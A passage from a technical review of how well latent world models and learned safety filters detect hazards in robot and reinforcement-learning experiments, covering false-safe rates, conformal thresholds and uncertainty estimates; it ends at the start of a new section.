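All three filters met the 2% target on average, but the filter that used the ordinary world model missed 15% of the dangers caused by the block. A filter can therefore have a low average miss rate and still miss many hazards of one type. Adding safety labels to the world model's training, as SafeDreamer does, barely helped in this maze. However, SafeDreamer also reconstructs images, which may preserve more of the scene. A separate encoder worked much better and left the planner's world model unchanged.

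## Direct tests of whether the head flags harm

To test whether a predictor recognises danger, researchers must compare its warnings with known outcomes. Nakamura and colleagues could do this for a simulated car because they could compute the right answer exactly. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports such tests on a real robot arm, using two cooking tasks in which an ordinary camera misses the danger.

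### Two ways to miss a danger

In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the system is currently unsafe. For example, a colour camera cannot measure the temperature of a pan. In a prediction gap, the harm is visible once it happens, but the observations are not enough to predict it. A camera can show spilled rice, but not whether an opaque bottle contains rice.

When an engineer writes the equations for a heating task, temperature is one of the variables, so the software can estimate it and track how uncertain that estimate is. A learned latent state may not include temperature, in which case the system can't track uncertainty about it either.

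In the estimation task, a Franka arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The failure labels came from an infrared camera. Kim and colleagues trained two world models on 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan, one using only colour images and the other using colour and infrared. They built a least-restrictive filter in each model and paired it with a policy that left the pan on the hotplate. Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

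In the prediction task, the arm tilted a bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. The policy proposed chunks of 16 actions, and a world model predicted the result of each chunk. Kim and colleagues recorded the highest failure probability in each predicted rollout. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model estimated the risk at below 20% for more than half of the chunks that caused a spill. A model that also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper made such a low estimate for only one chunk that caused a spill.

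### What accuracy hides

Kim and colleagues then measured how much each type of observation reveals about the current state. They trained a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs to label each observation safe or unsafe. They trained and tested the probe on recordings that were not used to train the world model.

| Observation | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Normalised mutual information |
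|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.870 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.969 | 0.983 | 0.801 |
| Wax, both | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.853 |
| Rice, colour | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| Rice, touch | 0.838 | 0.687 | 0.221 |
| Rice, both | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.968 |

On the colour images of wax, the probe's accuracy was 0.870, but its balanced accuracy, which gives the safe and unsafe classes equal weight, was only 0.626. A probe that always outputs "safe" would get a balanced accuracy of 0.5. If unsafe images were the minority, the two scores imply that the probe caught only 25% to 38% of them. For example, if 10% of the images were unsafe, it recognised 93% of the safe images and 32% of the unsafe ones.

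Normalised mutual information is the fraction of the uncertainty about the label that an observation removes. If 10% of images are unsafe, the initial uncertainty is 0.47 bits. A probe that always outputs "10% risk" removes none of this and scores 0, while one that is always right and certain scores 1. The colour images, which scored 0.221, would leave 0.37 bits of uncertainty, and the infrared images, which scored 0.801, would leave 0.09. Unlike accuracy, this score depends on how confident the probe is.

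The estimate is only a lower bound, because a better classifier might extract more from the same images. For the infrared images, the true score is 1 because Kim and colleagues computed the labels from those images, yet the estimate was 0.801. The wax scores also come from very little data. Kim and colleagues had 40 recordings for the probe and kept four of them for the final evaluation.

On the rice task, the head scores almost perfectly with colour images because spilled rice is easy to see. It scores poorly with touch alone, even though the robot trials showed that touch helps to predict a spill. Testing whether the head recognises a current spill therefore cannot reveal whether it fails to predict future ones.

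### Predictions 16 steps ahead

Kim and colleagues tested prediction by giving each world model three frames from a recording it had not trained on, having it predict the next 16 steps, and comparing the predicted outcome with the real one. The table's percentages and last column are calculated from the published shares of correct and incorrect predictions.

| World model | Unsafe outcomes missed | Safe outcomes flagged | Published F1 | F1 for detecting unsafe outcomes |
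|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 18% | 17% | 0.899 | 0.50 |
| Wax, colour and infrared | 20% | 0.4% | 0.986 | 0.87 |
| Rice, colour | 6% | 0.4% | 0.988 | 0.96 |
| Rice, colour and touch | 6% | 0% | 0.991 | 0.97 |

F1 treats one class as the "positive" one and ignores correct answers about the other:

F1 = 2 × correct positives / (2 × correct positives + both kinds of error)

The published F1 scores use "safe" as the positive class. The colour-only wax model correctly predicted "safe" for 75.1% of all rollouts and was wrong on 16.7%, which gives an F1 of 1.502/1.669 = 0.90. With "unsafe" as the positive class, the correct positives are only 8.3% of rollouts, and F1 falls to 0.50. A predictor of rare harm can therefore have a high F1 because most outcomes are safe.

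The two wax models missed about the same share of unsafe outcomes but differed in their false alarms, which people usually consider the less harmful error. In one recording, the robot lifted the pan safely, but the colour-only model predicted overheating. The avoiding policy chooses the action with the highest safety value, so if lifting the pan is rated as dangerous as leaving it, the policy won't favour lifting it. False alarms about safe actions like this one probably explain much of the 85% failure rate.

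On the rice task, the two models disagreed on only about 1% of rollouts in this test, although they had differed greatly in the robot trials. One likely reason is that many recorded rollouts start when rice is already falling or the bottle is clearly upright, so the outcome is easy to predict. The robot trials counted only the chunks that caused a spill. When Kim and colleagues looked only at rollouts on which the models disagreed, the model with the extra sensor was right 94% of the time on wax and 75% on rice.

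They also reproduced the estimation gap in a simulation. A vehicle heated up while it stood on a hot disc, but its colour image showed burn marks only after it had left the disc. The colour-only filter learned to keep the vehicle on the disc, which prevented the burn marks from appearing but let the vehicle overheat. With infrared, the vehicle accelerated off the disc in time. Both world models missed about 4% of unsafe outcomes in 16-step rollouts, so comparing their false-safe rates would not have shown that one filter would keep the vehicle in danger. Bengio and colleagues had described a similar problem in theory, where a system learns to predict the record of harm instead of the harm itself.

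### Training with infrared images

Deployed robots may not have an infrared camera, so Kim and colleagues tried using one only during training. The world model took colour images as input and had to reconstruct both the colour and infrared images.

This did not add information to the colour images, and the probe's normalised mutual information stayed low, at 0.15. But the F1 for 16-step predictions rose from 0.899 to 0.943. The robot results improved much more, again over 20 trials per filter:

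| World model | Pans lifted | Brightness at intervention (failure at 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 15% | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Colour, with infrared targets in training | 100% | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

Brightness here means the wax's brightness in the infrared image, which rises with temperature. The colour-only filter intervened at an average brightness well below the failure point, so it often flagged the danger early enough but then did not move the pan. When trained with infrared targets, the world model learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger. It still could not accurately estimate the wax's temperature, so its filter intervened earlier than the filter with an infrared camera, and at much more variable temperatures.

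This is good evidence that an extra sensor in training can help a world model learn the effects of actions. The experiment does not show whether the latent state or the predicted dynamics improved. Kim and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each training run, which probably makes all three filters look somewhat better than they would in a typical run.

### What a calibrated threshold costs

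To address the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues changed the threshold at which the filter intervenes, without changing the world model. They set the threshold using conformal prediction, the statistical method AnySafe uses to set its similarity threshold, with a target false-safe rate of 12%.

The filter accepts a chunk only if its predicted failure probability is below a threshold based on 50 recorded spills. Each spill has a highest failure probability that the model predicted for it, and the threshold is the sixth-lowest of these 50 values. If a new spill comes from the same conditions, its highest predicted probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 possible ranks, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is 6/51, or 11.8%.

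The threshold came out at 0.24 for the model with touch and at 0.02 for the colour-only model. The colour-only filter therefore blocks any chunk with a predicted spill risk of 2% or more. When the filters did not block the pour, the robot completed it. Each filter had 50 trials per bottle:

| Bottle | Pours allowed, colour only | Pours allowed, colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14% | 14% |
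| Empty | 18% | 60% |

Both filters allowed 7 spills in 50 trials, which is close to the target, but they also blocked many harmless pours. The colour-only filter blocked 82% of them, compared with 40% for the filter with touch. The colour-only filter also barely distinguished full bottles from empty ones, allowing both at nearly the same rate.

The guarantee holds for any predictor, even one that outputs random numbers, because a poor predictor gets a stricter threshold. Meeting the target is therefore no evidence that the predictor detects danger. The number of safe actions the filter blocks at that target is much more informative.

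The guarantee also requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded failures for a target false-safe rate of δ, as Mootz and colleagues note. The 50 spills in the rice experiment could be enough for a target of 2%, but a target of 0.1% would require 999. If the bottle, the policy or the lighting changes, the old spills may no longer represent the new ones, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

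Mootz and colleagues compare filters by their refusals, because every calibrated filter can meet the same target. They also measure how many refusals are unavoidable given the latent state.

If an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another, but both situations have the same latent state, a filter that uses only the latent state can't block the dangerous action without also blocking the safe one. Two latent states in recorded data are almost never identical, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one dangerous action.

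Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Cell | Safe actions | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 18 |

Cells B and C contain 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no dangerous action must refuse everything in B and C, and therefore at least 50% of the safe actions. A filter that refuses exactly B and C reaches this minimum.

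Mootz and colleagues tested the measure in their simulated maze, where a ball must avoid walls and a block. They divided the latent states into 100 groups and the actions into nine. As reported earlier, the filter with a separate safety encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two, at the same permitted miss rate of 2%. That filter also ranks first by overlap.

They also built 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball position, speed and action. The scenes in each pair differed only in the position of the block, which made the action dangerous in one and safe in the other. They then ran a planner with each filter for 150 episodes.

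| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Goals reached | Episodes ending in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| World model | 96–97% | 0% | 39% | 4% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 10% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 44–46% | 86% | 72% | 7% |

(The percentages of goals reached count only the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal.)

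The scene pairs are the clearest test of whether a latent state contains a particular hazard. The filter on the ordinary world model treated both scenes alike in all 600 pairs, refusing the action in 484 and accepting it in 116. It was also so cautious that it blocked the planner until time ran out in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and made far fewer contacts, though slightly more than with the other two filters.

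The overlap is better for ranking latent states than for predicting refusals. It depends on cell size, and fell to about 85% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the separate encoder when the latent states were divided into 200 groups instead of 100. A single dangerous action also makes every safe action in its cell count toward the overlap. The trained filters can distinguish between actions in the same cell, and they refused only 16% to 32% of safe actions.

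Some refusals also come from imperfect training rather than missing information. A classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and block, which contain everything relevant, still refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the one that used the separate encoder.

The filters differed most when the permitted miss rate was low. At 0.2%, the filter on the ordinary world model refused 67% of safe actions and the one with the separate encoder refused 28%. At 20%, all the filters refused about 4%. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model, and they calibrated the filters on random actions. The 2% target is not formally guaranteed for a planner's actions, since a planner can favour actions that the filter wrongly accepts.

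### Agents that come with scores for their cost predictor

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, evaluated the cost predictor of a complete agent during training. The agent, ITES, has a high-level policy that sets a subgoal about ten steps ahead and a low-level policy that moves the robot there. The cost predictor estimates the probability that a state is safe. The high-level policy is trained to choose subgoals that are likely to be safe according to this estimate, and the low-level policy is trained to avoid imagined states that are not.

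In a simulated C-shaped maze, a legged robot incurred a cost whenever it came too close to a wall. After initial training on 30,000 random steps, the cost model identified only 20% to 30% of the maze's hazardous states. Gorbov and colleagues conclude from the model's F1 curve that it became competent after about 500,000 steps.

The agent therefore began learning with a cost model that missed at least 70% of the hazardous states. This is a serious weakness early in training, because the high-level policy looks for subgoals that the model predicts are safe, including hazards it missed. The final policy reached the goal in 88% of episodes with an average cost of 15.2, within the budget of 25, which suggests that later training corrected many of these errors.

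The F1 curve is weak evidence about the trained robot. Gorbov and colleagues computed it on 30,000 steps by a random policy, which probably spends most of its time near the start, whereas the trained robot crosses the maze. The robot observes its own coordinates but not the walls, so the cost model has to memorise where the hazards are, and its scores would not carry over to another maze.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) reports a more useful score, because it is based on actions the trained agent carried out. The agent's hazard critic rated a non-negligible share of the unsafe actions as acceptable. This share, the false-safe rate, could not be calculated on two tasks because the agent committed no violations. A safe agent provides few examples of harm for testing its critic, so researchers would need to stage violations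 to get more.

### Scores that are hard to compare

Papers also use the same name for different errors. In the hazard-critic paper, the "false-negative rate" is the share of safe steps that the critic flags, which is a false-alarm rate. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), which evaluates risk heads on a latent world model, it is the share of collisions missed. That paper treats missed collisions as the most important error, but it compares methods at a fixed recall (the share of collisions detected) chosen on validation data. This largely fixes the share missed too, so false alarms are the more useful comparison.

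Scores also depend on how far ahead the predictor looks. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023) reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), for predictions of safety from camera images. For one predictor on a simulated pole-balancing task, the score rose from 0.03 at 20 steps ahead to 0.27 at 200, slightly worse than the 0.25 that always answering "50%" would score. Recalibration lowered the score at 200 steps to 0.19. These averages have a wide spread, but the predictions clearly get worse further ahead.

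Scoring the two classes separately avoids some of these problems. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) reports the accuracy of failure classifiers separately for failures and non-failures. Classifiers with a pretrained image network did noticeably better than those with one trained from scratch.

*Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that use websites. It tests whether a predicted web page keeps the evidence needed to decide if an action is safe. The test set has 2,400 unsafe examples and 600 safe ones, so a predictor that calls everything unsafe would be 80% accurate. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy as a main measure and also reports false-safe decisions.

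### The evaluations that exist

Wang and colleagues divide the evaluation of world models into four levels: the model's predictions, the plans based on them, the agent's behaviour, and its operation over time. The representative evaluations they compare cover calibration, robustness to new environments, cost, collisions and how well a model ranks policies, but none has a false-safe rate as its main measure. The SafeDreamer and SPOWL papers do not report one for their cost predictors either, although both agents depend on these predictors to reject plans.

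Wang and colleagues also found no established test of how well a world model ranks dangerous plans, which is the most relevant test for an agent with a planner. They recommend evaluating the same set of plans, from the same starting situation, in both the world model and an independent simulator. Researchers would then count the unsafe plans that the model predicts to be safe, the safe plans it rejects, and the dangerous plans among its highest-ranked choices.

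This check would not show whether the planner had overlooked a safer plan, so Wang and colleagues suggest also measuring how often the set of plans includes a known safe one.

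## Stress tests with a wrong or uncertain world model

Most of the tests so far gave the predictor situations similar to its training data. Outside that data, the world model can supply the wrong latent state. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that must stay out of a round region and a rectangular one. The training data contained no drives into the rectangle. When the world model imagined one, the imagined car jumped to a safe position elsewhere. A classifier that rates this position as safe is correct, but a filter that relies on that rating would let the real car drive into the rectangle.

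One remedy is to estimate the world model's uncertainty and rely less on its predictions when that uncertainty is high. This only helps if the uncertainty is high where the predictions are wrong or in dangerous situations, and experiments have given conflicting results on how often that is true.

### Counting unfamiliar states as failures

Seo and colleagues extended the latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues and called the result UNISafe. Alongside the world model, they train an ensemble of networks that each predict the next latent state from the current state and action. Each network outputs a normal distribution. Its width reflects randomness in the environment, while disagreement between the networks reflects epistemic uncertainty. To isolate the disagreement, UNISafe computes

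u = H(average of the networks' distributions) − average of H(each network's distribution)

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same distribution, u is 0, however wide that distribution is. If five networks predict equally wide distributions that do not overlap, u is ln 5, or about 1.6.

A state counts as unfamiliar when u exceeds a threshold ε. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, using only held-out recordings of familiar situations because nobody has a sample of the unforeseen ones. For each recording, they find the level of u that only a small share of its steps exceed, and they choose ε so that most recordings have a level below it. This limits false alarms on familiar data but does not guarantee how many dangerous states the filter will catch. In the rice-pouring trials, Kim and colleagues set the threshold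 from recorded spills, so it did limit missed spills.

The filter then lowers the failure classifier's margin l(z) in unfamiliar states:

new margin = min{ l(z), κ × (ε − u) }

with κ a positive constant. Suppose the classifier gives a comfortable margin of 0.4, but u is 1.2 and ε is 1.0. With κ = 1, the new margin is −0.2, so the state counts as a failure. The safety Bellman equation carries this backwards in time, and the avoiding policy learns to steer away from unfamiliar states before it is too late to turn back.

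Seo and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car, using 1,000 safe drives and no failures as training data. The percentages below are calculated from their published rates.

| How the filter recognises unfamiliar states | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement, calibrated threshold | 5% | 7% |
| The same, threshold 0.3 higher | 57% | 2% |
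| The same, threshold 0.3 lower | 4% | 15% |
| Ensemble variance | 3% | 12% |
| Rarity of the latent state and action | 13% | 2% |
| Rarity of the latent state alone | 44% | 1% |

The filter detected a danger that nobody had labelled. The last row confirms the problem with the jumping car, because an imagined state often looks normal even when the step that led to it was abnormal. But the test suits the method, because the training drives never entered the forbidden region, so the unfamiliar and dangerous regions were nearly the same by design.

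A harder test used a simulated Franka arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The training data included safe and failed attempts, and each filter ran from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did neither | Time overriding the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
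| Unfamiliar states only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

By adding unfamiliar states to the known failures, UNISafe cut the failure rate from 30% to 20%, but it intervened about five times as often as the filter without uncertainty. Using uncertainty without failure labels worked about as well as using the labels alone. The ensemble-variance version failed slightly less often but left over a quarter of the attempts unfinished, which Seo and colleagues attribute to its reacting to randomness as well as to missing data.

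Seo and colleagues trained the filter on 720 attempts at the block-stacking game Jenga with a real robot arm, 90 of which failed. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter that did not account for uncertainty. When a person controlled the arm, UNISafe let them tilt blocks and ease them out, but intervened when their movements were erratic.

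Seo and colleagues note that the ensemble is a separate module that imitates the world model, so it may not show where the world model itself is uncertain. They add that predictions can also be wrong in familiar situations.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks the error of a long imagined rollout. They trained the recurrent world model used in the Dreamer agents, the family SafeDreamer belongs to, on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, with five random seeds each. A decoder translated each latent state into body positions, so they could run the same actions in the simulator and measure how far the imagined body was from the simulated one.

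They started 50-step rollouts from the states with the lowest and the highest ensemble disagreement. The error grew along the rollout in both cases. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts that started from low-disagreement states. In the others, it started high but soon fell to the same low level while the error kept growing.

Berger and colleagues explain this gap between error and uncertainty by an attractor effect. The transition network has learned mostly from common situations, so its predictions tend to drift towards them, even when the real body is doing something else. Once the rollout reaches familiar latent states, the networks in the ensemble agree again. In a comparison model that predicts joint positions and velocities directly, an unfamiliar start led to unstable predictions and high uncertainty, so the error was visible. The evidence for the attractor comes from two-dimensional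 plots of the rollouts, and they describe it as an observation and not a definitive finding. The gap is better supported, with 500 rollouts per setting.

The model's reward predictions were also systematically too high when it imagined rollouts without new images, though they were accurate when it received a real image at every step. Berger and colleagues suggest this happens because the familiar states that rollouts drift towards come mostly from successful behaviour. They did not test a cost head, but the same drift would probably make one underestimate harm, because a trained agent's familiar states are also mostly safe. A rollout that should end in a collision could drift towards ordinary driving, and the head would correctly predict zero cost for each imagined state.

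This matters more for some uses of uncertainty than for others. In UNISafe, the safety value depends on the worst margin along the path, so one step above the uncertainty threshold is enough to mark the whole path as unsafe. A planner that averages uncertainty over a plan is more vulnerable. If u is 1.0 on the first of 15 steps and 0.1 on the rest, the average is 0.16, which is lower than that of a plan that stays in familiar states with a constant u of 0.2.

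### Comparing predictions with observations

*When World Models Lie* measures the model's prediction error while the robot is running, as the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the next camera image. The filter keeps a record of recent errors.

The filter uses a record of the model's past prediction errors to draw a ball around the next predicted state, with a radius q that should cover the true state most of the time. It then uses the lowest safety value in the ball rather than the value of the predicted state. Suppose the filter intervenes when this lowest value falls below 0.15, and the predicted state has a value of 0.30. If the model has been accurate, the ball is small, the lowest value inside might be 0.25, and the robot continues. After several large errors, the ball is larger and might include a state with a value of 0.05,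 in which case the avoiding policy takes over.

The radius adapts by a rule called adaptive conformal inference. The filter picks q so that a share α of recent errors would exceed it, then adjusts α after every step:

new α = α + 0.05 × (0.2 − miss)

where miss is 1 if the last error exceeded q and 0 otherwise. From α = 0.20, a miss lowers α to 0.16, which enlarges the ball. A correct coverage raises it to 0.21, which shrinks the ball slightly. The two adjustments balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. A cap on q, set from calibration recordings, stops the filter from considering latent states that are too far from anything realistic. The filter starts at this cap because it has no errors on record yet.

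The method's theorem gives a loose bound for short episodes. At the settings used in simulation, it guarantees with 95% probability that the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T, where T is the number of steps. In an episode of 100 steps, the error can therefore exceed the radius on up to 47% of steps. The theorem covers only the prediction error, not the number of accidents, and it assumes that the new episode resembles the calibration recordings.

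Prediction error can detect a change in dynamics that disagreement between networks misses. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The car's position, heading and steering were all familiar, so the networks agreed on a prediction that was no longer correct. The prediction error rose as soon as the car sped up, and the new filter steered it away in time. The car also crashed with ACoFi, another adaptive filter, which adjusts its threshold by comparing the safety critic with the critic's own training target. Both came from the same wrong model.

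The next test used a simulated Franka arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the world model had only the ordinary errors of a trained model, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. The researchers then made the model worse by changing the time step it assumed or by feeding it delayed images. Under these conditions, the new filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it repeatedly classified the arm's state as unfamiliar and could not get back to a familiar one.

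A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recorded attempts with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total.

| Condition | Filters that rescued many failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Same conditions as training | All four |
| Sudden, forceful throw | The new filter and UNISafe |
| Images delayed by 10 steps | Mainly the new filter |

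With delayed images, the best of the other filters rescued half as many attempts as the new one. At 15 steps per second, a delay of 10 steps is two thirds of a second. Delayed images look normal, which probably explains why UNISafe's score changed little. The new filter needs about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available. Since the runs were replays, the recorded policy did not react to the filter's interventions, so the trial did not measure how often the robot would have finished the task afterwards.

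The main weakness of this method is that it must observe an error before it becomes more cautious. If the first large error is the accident itself, as when the robot touches an object that breaks immediately, the method reacts too late. UNISafe can flag an unfamiliar action before the robot takes it.

### Planning and learning within the known region

Uncertainty can also constrain the planner or the agent's training, an idea older than latent safety filters. *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (2021) defines unsafe regions as those where the model is highly uncertain, and its planner directs the agent towards states where uncertainty is low. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost and adjusts the weight of this term during training. Wendl and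 colleagues later used a similar inflated cost.

When uncertainty is added to the predicted cost, the designer has to decide how much predicted harm one unit of uncertainty is worth. MUARL, the agent in *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this fixed weight by limiting cost and uncertainty separately. Its planner uses a Lagrange multiplier for each, and the two adapt independently. The cost limit constrains plans through well-known hazards, while the uncertainty limit constrains plans through unknown territory, even if the cost head predicts 0 there.

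MUARL builds on TD-MPC2, which SPOWL also extends. It uses evidential deep learning to estimate both the environment's randomness and the uncertainty due to limited knowledge, with one network in a single pass. This takes less computation than running an ensemble for every imagined step. In a navigation task with a simulated vehicle, its estimates detected unfamiliar situations better than an ensemble did. On Safety-Gymnasium, MUARL variants had lower total cost than model-free agents and other model-based ones, with competitive reward. These results support the complete agent, but isolating the effect of the uncertainty limit would require comparing the same planner with the cost limit alone and with both limits.

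Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use uncertainty to make exploration safer. Their agent, Dyna-SAuR, has no latent state. It predicts physical quantities such as positions and velocities, and an engineer defines which states are failures. Training repeats a cycle:

1. An ensemble learns the dynamics from the data collected so far.
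2. A safety filter trains inside this model. It earns 1 for every step that is both safe and certain. If the rollout enters a failure state or an uncertain region, it ends with a penalty of 1/(1−γ).
3. A control policy trains with the filter switched on and collects new data in the environment.
4. The new data enlarge the region in which the model is certain, so the next filter can allow more.

The model also adds up its uncertainty along each rollout and stops the rollout when the sum gets too large, because small errors accumulate.

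At each step, the filter outputs a vector u that defines a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions. If the policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed one. The direction of u sets which side of the boundary is allowed, and its length, between 0 and 1, sets how many actions are forbidden. For a cart that accepts a push between −1 and 1, u = 0.25 allows every push above −0.5, and u = 0.75 allows only those above 0.5. If the policy proposes −0.2 in the second case, the cart receives a push of 0.5. Training slightly penalizes longer vectors, so the filter learns not to forbid more than it needs to.

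Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In one, a cart balancing a pole had to reach a goal close to a forbidden area. The other used a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than every comparison method, including PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and at most one failure per seed on the cart task. Among the agents with a safety mechanism, it got the most reward on the cart task and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker. An agent with the same kind of model but no safety mechanism consistently got more reward.

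Dyna-SAuR reduced training failures much more than the latent agents did, but it started with a batch of recorded data and a correct definition of failure. In ablations on the cart task, Eisele and colleagues changed the form of the filter's output, the penalty for restrictiveness and the choice of starting states. All of these ablations kept the rule against uncertain regions, so they do not measure how much that rule contributed. On the walker, the return stopped improving early, and Eisele and colleagues list slow growth of the certain region in high-dimensional tasks as a limitation.

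Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) defend the premise behind Dyna-SAuR in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*. They argue that epistemic uncertainty is a valid stand-in for model error if the networks have enough capacity, and they show an example in which the two have similar patterns. Their findings are compatible with those of *Biased Dreams*, which Frauenknecht also worked on, because their models predict physical states while *Biased Dreams* concerns latent rollouts.

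### A penalty on uncertainty that raised collisions

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, found that uncertainty can be a poor guide even when the model's predictions are reasonable. A simulated robot with a 32-beam, 5-metre lidar had to cross a 10-by-10-metre arena. The arena had eight fixed and four moving obstacles, placed differently in each episode. An episode ended when the robot hit an obstacle, reached the goal or had taken 200 steps.

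Wang trained four world models on the same 200 recorded episodes and gave them all the same planner, which compared 50 action sequences of 10 steps. Each model ran for 200 test episodes.

| World model | Prediction error after 10 steps | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent latent model (as in Dreamer) | 0.72 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.90 | 38% |
| Physics equations with a learned correction | 1.18 | 18% |
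| Single network without physics | 1.47 | 14% |

The most accurate model had half the error of the least accurate one, but the three single models earned statistically equivalent reward. The ensemble had the second-lowest error but the most collisions, so low average prediction error did not ensure safety.

In the main experiment, Wang kept the world model and the planner fixed and added a risk term to the planner's cost. The four risk terms were:

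- the world model's uncertainty along the plan
- the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle
- the predicted time until the robot comes within 0.4 metres of one
- the output of a small network trained on past collision labels, which is in effect a cost head

Each setting used the same 200 starting situations.

| Weight of the risk term | Uncertainty | Collision predictor | Distance | Time to collision |
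|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 4% | 12% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 1% | 11% |

Wang also compared the uncertainty with the robot's true distance to obstacles in about 50,000 states. The correlation was 0.11 overall, 0.04 in open space, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Once the lidar has detected a moving obstacle, the model can predict it well, so the uncertainty near it is low. Uncertainty was highest in open areas with little data. A planner that avoids uncertainty therefore moves from open space into narrow passages, where uncertainty is low but collisions are more likely.

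The increase from 26% to 34% is only 16 more collisions in 200 episodes. If the two sets of episodes were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The paired design should make the comparison more precise, but Wang's reported test compares the uncertainty penalty with the collision predictor rather than with no penalty. The evidence that the uncertainty penalty failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased collisions. The 26% baseline matches none of the four collision rates in the first experiment, so some setting probably changed between the two experiments.

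The good results for the other signals also need some caution. The distance signal uses the obstacles' current positions, and a collision is defined as a distance of nearly zero, so the signal is close to the correct answer. Few robots have a sensor that measures how near a bag is to spilling. Wang lists the collision predictor's inputs as the robot's own position, heading, velocities and action. These do not include the obstacles, which are in new places every episode, yet the predictor ranked a collision state above a safe one 97% of the time. Those inputs alone seem insufficient for that score, so either the description is incomplete or the score needs checking. The results also count only collisions, not how often the robot reached the goal.

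### Where the findings conflict

Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and harm has a sharp boundary. Dyna-SAuR used complete physical states, so its results do not contradict the claim. UNISafe and MUARL are closer to Wang's setting, but they use uncertainty differently. Wang's planner had no other risk term, so it relied on uncertainty alone to detect obstacles. UNISafe keeps its failure classifier and MUARL keeps its cost limit, and both use uncertainty for situations where their predictors have no relevant training data.

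The remaining disagreement is about whether uncertainty helps predict harm, which depends largely on how the data were collected. Seo and colleagues' first car learned from drives that avoided the forbidden region, so the unfamiliar region was the dangerous one. In Wang's arena, the unfamiliar places were mostly empty. A robot that learns from careful human demonstrations is more like the first case, while one that has already explored and crashed widely is more like the second. An agent can also move from the first case to the second during training, as its accidents add data from the dangerous regions.

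Wang recommends testing any risk signal against recorded harm before using it, and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3. The test is easy to run and would have ruled out the uncertainty penalty in the arena. But it only covers recorded harms, whereas UNISafe's uncertainty is meant to warn of harms missing from the data. To test that, researchers have to leave a known hazard out of the training data and count how often the filter still avoids it, as Seo and colleagues did with the car.

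## Recorded driving data and learned cost volumes

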